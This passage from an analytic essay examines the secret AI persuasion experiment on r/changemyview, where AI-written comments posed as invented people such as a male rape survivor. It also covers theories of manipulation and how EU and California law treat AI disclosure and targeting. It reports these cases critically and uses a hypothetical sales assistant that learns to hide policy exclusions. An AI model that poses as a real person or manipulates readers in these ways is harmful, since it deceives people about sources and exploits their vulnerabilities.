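The personalised comments did better than about 99% of the forum's regular commenters. However, this result comes from an unfinished study and covers only 478 posts, because the researchers left out 583 that were later deleted. It also doesn't show that secrecy made the comments persuasive, since no comment was labelled as AI-generated. Profiling seems to have added very little, because the generic comments did almost as well.

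According to the draft, no member raised the concern that AI had written the comments. But Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that within two weeks Reddit had stopped 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts from posting visibly, while the other 13 continued to post.

Some of the comments made no personal claims, such as one in praise of Costco's chicken. In others, the supposed author was a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, or a worker at a domestic violence shelter who had "seen firsthand" how a narrative of men against women hurts vulnerable people. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* prints the supposed survivor's comment, which says he was 15 and everyone called him a "lucky kid".

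Such lapses were common. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used an AI model to classify 1,532 of the comments. The model labelled 43% as making a first-person claim to some identity and 65% as appealing to personal experience, although a language model has no such experience. It also labelled 46% as referring to the other person's identity, but this overstates how often the comments targeted anyone, since one of the examples counts only because it mentions teenagers.

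The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators said they would have refused permission. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes one moderator as saying that the researchers "were actively manipulating members of the subreddit". Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

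The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. When the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but said the risks were minimal, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the public outcry, it promised stricter reviews. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the researchers were responsible, not the university, because the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently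 stopped using the data.

### What the researchers hid, and how they defended it

On the outcome reading, there is little to condemn in the experiment. Every direct reply on the forum has to challenge the original post, so members knew that the commenters wanted to change their minds. They didn't know that the motive was research. That might matter to someone who wants to hear only from people who believe what they write, but the research motive gave the researchers no stake in any particular conclusion.

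On the mechanism reading, the personalised comments were manipulative if their targets would have discounted them on learning about the profiling. The other comments may also count as manipulative on this reading, because members could not have known that the judge had picked each reply over 15 alternatives. Klenk's account more directly implies that all the comments were manipulative, provided that the judge looked for the reply most likely to persuade rather than the one with the best reasons.

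On the broad source reading, every comment was manipulative, including the one about chicken. On the narrower reading, only the comments written as the survivor, the shelter worker and the other invented people were manipulative. The narrower reading gives no grounds for accusing the researchers of faking a crowd, because they spread the 1,532 comments over 1,515 threads and so seldom posted twice in the same discussion.

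The narrower version seems to me too weakly supported by theory alone, but the survivor's comment makes a strong case for it.

A reader who wants to know how male survivors see their own experience can't check this survivor's account and has to rely on his being real, whereas anyone can assess the case for Costco's chicken by trying it.

The reliable-assumptions test has two versions, one based on what people actually assume and the other on what they are entitled to assume. Both give the same result for this forum, which makes the case unusually clear. Because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments, members had good reason to expect human commenters and a right to complain when they didn't get them.

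The researchers described the forum as "an ethical scenario, where people ask for arguments against views they hold". This answers the outcome reading well and is a reasonable defence of the comments that contained only arguments. It doesn't justify the invented survivor, because people who ask for arguments haven't asked for made-up testimony.

The researchers also maintained that "an unaware setting was necessary", because people who have consented to a study can't show how they behave when unaware of attempts to persuade them. But members of r/changemyview expect attempts to persuade them. They didn't know about the AI model, the profiling or the false identities, and the researchers needed a separate justification for hiding each. The researchers had the best case for hiding the model, because they wanted to see how people respond to comments they don't know are AI-written, and labelling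 the comments would have prevented that. Posing as a rape survivor seems unnecessary for finding out whether a model can argue well.

The moderators, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, replied that it "is not necessary to experiment on non-consenting human subjects". Shen and colleagues, for instance, hid a chatbot's goals from paid volunteers and told them afterwards. The Zurich researchers reasonably objected that paid volunteers in artificial settings may behave differently. But even if secrecy was necessary, that would at most justify the manipulation; it wouldn't show that the researchers didn't manipulate people.

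### When nobody knows why a text persuades

The researchers may not have known why one reply earned a delta and another didn't. Developers of AI models are often in the same position. People can't conceal a mechanism they don't know about, but they can conceal that they are relying on one. A doctor who prescribes a drug that nobody fully understands isn't concealing how it works, but if she secretly puts it in her patient's tea, she is concealing that he is taking it.

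The Zurich researchers knew they had put 16 drafts through a tournament. They could have warned each reader about this, even if nobody could tell her what to look for.

The mechanism reading also requires that she would have discounted the comment if she had recognised how it worked. She probably would have if it persuaded her by flattering her, but probably not if it persuaded her because its evidence was better. When nobody knows why it persuaded her, nobody can say whether the comment meets this condition, although it either does or doesn't.

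Experiments could narrow this down, for example by removing the flattery from a comment and testing whether it still persuades. Jaidka and Ahmed identify features that such experiments might test. Using a model, they found references to outside sources in 75% of the comments and disagreement or correction in 93%. They also found that 44% contained cues for the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But they didn't compare the comments that earned deltas with those that didn't, so their counts don't show whether these features made the comments persuasive.

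### Whether the deployer's intention is enough

The Georgetown article by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum requires that the influencer intend to hide something. Klenk notes that AI systems are generally thought to lack intentions, and cites work suggesting that manipulation may emerge from their automated behaviour without any user intending it. If models have no intentions, then on the Georgetown account they cannot manipulate anyone, though a person who deploys one still can.

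The owner's intention is enough to make the insurance case manipulative if he told the assistant to favour the sponsor and keep quiet about it, just as it would be if he had printed a misleading brochure. The Reddit case is only slightly harder, because the researchers stressed that they hadn't written any of the comments, and a model may have invented the rape survivor without being told to. But they also said they had reviewed every comment. Whoever approved that one knew the survivor didn't exist and let readers believe he did, much as a politician lies if she knowingly reads out a speechwriter's lie.

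Most deployed systems have no such reviewer. Suppose the owner of the shopping assistant trains it only to sell as many policies as possible, and it learns to mention the worst exclusions last, when customers have stopped reading. The owner didn't intend to hide anything, so on the Georgetown account he hasn't manipulated anyone. This gives him an incentive not to find out what his assistant does.

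A better rule would also cover an owner who knows that the system is misleading people or ignores an obvious risk that it will. The account of behavioural advertising that includes influencers who "disregarded" their targets' lack of awareness already partly adopts this rule. Under this rule, the owner becomes a manipulator at the latest when he receives complaints and leaves the assistant running.

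If the owner took reasonable care and had no warning, it seems more accurate to say that a hidden influence steered his customers but nobody manipulated them. Klenk would still call the assistant manipulative because its function is to sell, not to reveal reasons. The disagreement matters less than it may seem, since the customers have lost the same money either way and the owner ought to fix the assistant once he finds out.

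### What happens when readers expect AI text

Readers' assumptions about who writes what they read are probably changing quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. Readers' expectations about AI writing presumably vary between countries too, though people who use AI don't necessarily expect other people's writing to come from it.

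If the reliable-assumptions test depends on what people actually assume, the charity's unlabelled essay might be a hidden influence in one country and not in another. It would stop being a hidden influence anywhere as readers everywhere got used to AI text. That seems acceptable for the essay, because someone who thinks a model may well have written it isn't misled by the missing label.

It is much less acceptable for invented people. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report argued that the Reddit experiment had only broken "a trust that was deceptive and misplaced to begin with". If everyone came to agree and assumed that any survivor they met online might be invented, a fake survivor would no longer count as a hidden influence under this version of the test, because he would not contradict anyone's assumptions. Meanwhile, nobody would believe real survivors. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at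 Cornell, similarly asked whether r/changemyview could still serve its purpose if members stopped trusting that they were talking to people.

The version of the test based on what people are entitled to assume avoids this result, but it makes "hidden" a partly moral term. This is less of a problem for the forum, because it had a published rule against AI comments. The rule entitled members to expect human commenters, and anyone can look it up without first settling a moral dispute. The open web often has no such rule, so applying the test there requires settling what readers are morally entitled to assume.

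Labelling also changes what readers can infer when a label is missing. Suppose AI models write half of all posts and nobody labels them. Readers should then assume that any given post has a 50% chance of being AI-written. If people label 80% of the AI posts, only one in six unlabelled posts comes from a model, and readers can reasonably take a missing label as a sign of a human author. Someone who leaves the label off then benefits from the honesty of everyone who uses one. Leaving it off can therefore mislead readers because most other people disclose, even if it misled hardly anyone before labels existed.

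## Which hidden facts the law requires to be disclosed

A charity that publishes an AI-written essay about flu vaccines can find out whether it must label the essay by checking which facts the law requires it to disclose, without needing a theory of manipulation. Legislators have written separate rules for different facts. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act restricts how AI systems may influence people. Article 50 requires companies and other organisations to disclose that someone is dealing with an AI system or reading certain kinds of AI-generated text. Another EU regulation covers who paid for a political advertisement and how they targeted it, and a California law covers bots that pass for people.

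The Article 5 ban has applied since February 2025. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems. It didn't roll back any rules already in force, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, notes that it added two prohibited practices. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, although providers of older systems had until 2 December to start adding machine-readable marks to those systems' output. No fine under either article seems to have been made public by early December. For now, the main guidance on how the rules apply to persuasion comes from the European Commission, whose guidelines don't bind the courts.

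### The ban on manipulative techniques

The Commission's first draft of Article 5 covered only "subliminal techniques", which are hidden by definition. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* recounts, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. Under the final text of Article 5(1)(a), a practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions:

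1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have.
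4. This causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first kind of technique comes close to the mechanism reading. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, describe a subliminal technique as one that can influence a person while she is unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on her. But the Commission doesn't require such ignorance for the other two kinds, and says the ban also covers techniques that people know about but can't control or resist. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the provision as targeting AI that manipulates people "without the individual noticing", which is too narrow on the Commission's view. A chatbot that openly tempted a recovering alcoholic to drink, as Adams tempted Wilson, could break the law even if she understood what it was doing.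 The Commission can apply the ban without deciding whether that would be manipulation or coercion.

No one has to intend the manipulation, either. The European Commission points out that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they lead to better ratings. The Commission makes an exception for incidental effects, as long as the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was likely. This is close to the rule suggested earlier for the owner of the shopping assistant.

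Disclosure helps a company under Article 5 but doesn't guarantee that its system is legal. The Commission calls visible labels on chatbots and deepfakes a mitigating measure because they make deception less likely. It adds in a footnote that some techniques may still distort people's behaviour "despite the information notices", and that the ban can then apply. Elsewhere it says that an informed decision requires knowing the relevant information, including how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour. Taken literally, this raises Sunstein's question about cigarette warnings again, because hardly anyone in a conversation knows how it is affecting them at the time.

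The harm requirement keeps such passages from outlawing much of advertising. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the Commission weighs how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises or temporary discomfort normally don't count. Legislators can therefore leave "manipulative" undefined, since courts never have to decide whether some mild flattery is manipulative. But the requirement also means that a system can legally take a decision away from someone if the resulting harm isn't serious enough, which is odd for a rule whose stated purpose is to protect autonomy.

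### Saying that a machine is involved

Article 50(1) requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. Article 50(4) requires professional users of AI systems to label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include politics and public health among these matters, and count opinions as information. When the Commission approved the text in July, it said the guidelines would apply only once it had formally adopted them in every official language. By early November, the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered the translations and described the guidelines as adopted.

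Without its exceptions, Article 50(4) resembles the broad source reading, but the main exception brings it much nearer to the narrow one. Nobody has to label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must deal with the substance and include fact-checking, so correcting the spelling or having a second AI system check the text isn't enough. The European Commission adds that readers should be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them. The charity's essay therefore needs no label, which seems right.

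The same essay posted under the name of an invented nurse doesn't qualify for the exception unless the charity reveals that it is responsible. But the charity can apparently comply with Article 50(4) just by adding an AI label, and readers will still believe the nurse is real. The rule on deepfakes covers only images, audio and video. EU consumer law forbids traders to pose as consumers, but a charity urging people to get vaccinated isn't selling anything. Article 50 therefore deals least directly with this kind of false source, even though it misleads readers most.

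Personalised text can fall outside Article 50(4). Text counts as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, which excludes private correspondence. If software writes a different letter for each resident of a street, the letters may not need labels. The bus-lane letter could fall outside the rule because the sender wrote it for one reader.

The Act also places no duty on someone who posts AI-written arguments on social media in a purely personal capacity to label them. Systems developed and used solely for scientific research are excluded too. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI system from a human in conversation. Researchers repeating the r/changemyview experiment might therefore be exempt from Article 50, though not from data protection law or research ethics standards.

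A provider need not disclose that a chatbot is a chatbot if this is obvious. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt, and says that people who know chatbots exist may still not recognise one when it writes to them. Defenders of the reliable-assumptions test can draw the same distinction. The Commission also wants AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, to disclose whom they are acting for, which is often more useful to know than that they are artificial. But Article 50(1) mentions only the artificial nature of the system, so a court might not read it as requiring agents to name their client.

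In June, the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice that gives companies practical steps for meeting these duties (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code asks providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking and deployers to label deepfakes and certain texts.

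California's bot law, passed in 2018, is much narrower. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the user does this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message, with the aim of encouraging a sale or influencing a vote. A bot that hides what it is while giving voters accurate arguments doesn't clearly break this rule, so legislators seem to have aimed at a kind of fraud rather than at hidden sources in general. Anyone who discloses the bot is safe from liability under this law, even if the bot misleads people about something else. The EU gives no such protection, and the Commission stresses that meeting the duties in Article 50 doesn't make a use of AI lawful.

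### Who paid, and whom they targeted

The EU's regulation on political advertising, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, covers advertisements whether or not AI was involved. Each advertisement must state that it is political advertising and name its sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. It must also indicate which election or legislative process it concerns, if there is one, and whether the advertiser used targeting. A fuller notice gives details such as the amounts spent.

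The regulation also limits the targeting of online political advertisements. An advertiser may use personal data to choose an audience only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It may not build profiles from especially sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. It must tell people which groups it targeted, what kinds of data it used and whether an AI system was involved. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025 and blamed these rules, so a side effect of the regulation has been to remove many openly paid messages from the largest platforms.

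If the city's decision about the bus lane counts as a regulatory process, the developer would have to put his name on the letter. He wouldn't have to explain why he brought up ambulances, because the regulation's targeting rules don't cover paper letters. If he sent the message online, he probably couldn't use a guess about the father's heart at all.

### Two advertisements about a community centre

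Suppose a party runs an online advertisement about its opponents' plan to close a community centre. The text is accurate, but the advertisement doesn't disclose that an AI model wrote it. A second advertisement names the party and has a clear AI label. It warns a 45-year-old widower that if the centre closes, he will have nobody to talk to for the rest of his life. The party's software shows him this advertisement because his online activity suggests that he is lonely.

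| Rule | Accurate, with no AI label | Labelled, and aimed at his loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Legal | Probably legal, unless it does him serious harm |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Needs a label, unless someone reviewed it and takes responsibility | Complies |
| EU political advertising regulation | Must name the party | Needs his explicit consent to the targeting, and an explanation of it |
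| California's bot law | Probably legal | Legal |

The second advertisement is clearly the more objectionable, but Article 50 can apply only to the first. The European Commission gives messages tailored to someone's personal data or vulnerabilities as an example of a manipulative technique under Article 5. However, Article 5 also requires harm, and the widower's changed vote is not a physical, psychological or financial harm to him. The Commission mentions harm to society mainly as something that can compound the other kinds. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and the Commission says that loneliness is not such a situation. It adds that exploiting loneliness might still fall under Article 5(1)(a), but that provision also requires harm.

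Only the political advertising regulation gives the targeted voter much protection. The party has broken the law if it bought his data from a broker or never asked for his consent, even if it labels the ad accurately. If he did consent, perhaps months ago on a page he barely read, the law may allow the party to use his data to frighten him.

### Separate duties or one general ban

In his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein defends a broader right not to be manipulated. He defines manipulation roughly as trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, and he doesn't think lawmakers need to resolve every borderline case before acting. But he recognizes that a legal ban on everything that fits this definition would be vague and too broad, so he would start with particular practices, especially those that take people's money without their real consent.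 He compares the worst of these practices to theft.

An approximate definition of manipulation is a sensible way to treat hidden fees. Lawmakers can ban companies from concealing a charge until the last page without deciding whether Mike manipulated Janice. The definition helps less with the widower, who loses no money. It is also riskier in politics, where officials could use it against their opponents' most effective advertisements. Many good political messages frighten people, sometimes about real dangers.

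Separate disclosure duties avoid much of this danger. A regulator can check whether an advertisement names its sponsor without judging the message or proving that it changed anyone's mind. But each duty covers only the fact it specifies, and an accurate notice can still be useless. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere. In experiments, labels saying that an AI wrote a message did little to make it less persuasive.

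Klenk's worry that governments will educate the public when they should restrain the influencers applies here too. A widower who reads in a notice that software chose him because he seemed lonely has to work out what that means, discount the message and calm himself down, while the party only has to write a sentence. People who are lonely, tired or ill are the least able to do this work, and they are also the people an advertiser looking for weaknesses will find. Disclosure still helps them somewhat, because journalists and rival parties can read the notices and complain on their behalf.

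In *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice* (2022), Kirsten Martin, a professor of technology ethics, suggests regulating companies that are in a position to manipulate, instead of trying to identify each instance. She accepts that manipulation is covert, and adds that it exploits a particular person's vulnerabilities and serves interests that diverge from that person's. In her view, a company that knows people's weaknesses and can reach them while they are deciding is already dangerous, whether or not anyone can prove what it did. She would have outside auditors check companies that trade in personal data, and would hold websites responsible for the third parties they let track and target their users. These duties wouldn't depend on measuring any harm, because her objection is that manipulation undermines choice.

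Martin's proposal puts the burden on companies, which answers Klenk's worry better than a label does. But it suits commerce better than politics. Martin wants safeguards to align a company's interests with those of the people it targets, and nobody can require a political party to share the interests of a voter who may prefer its opponents. The proposal also does nothing about someone who invents a nurse and has no data on anybody.

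There is a good case for combining these approaches. A duty to name the sponsor suits cases where readers can use that information, and a ban like Article 5 suits influences that people can't resist even when they know about them. The most useful rule for the widower is the limit on what data the party may use to find him, since it works even if he notices nothing.
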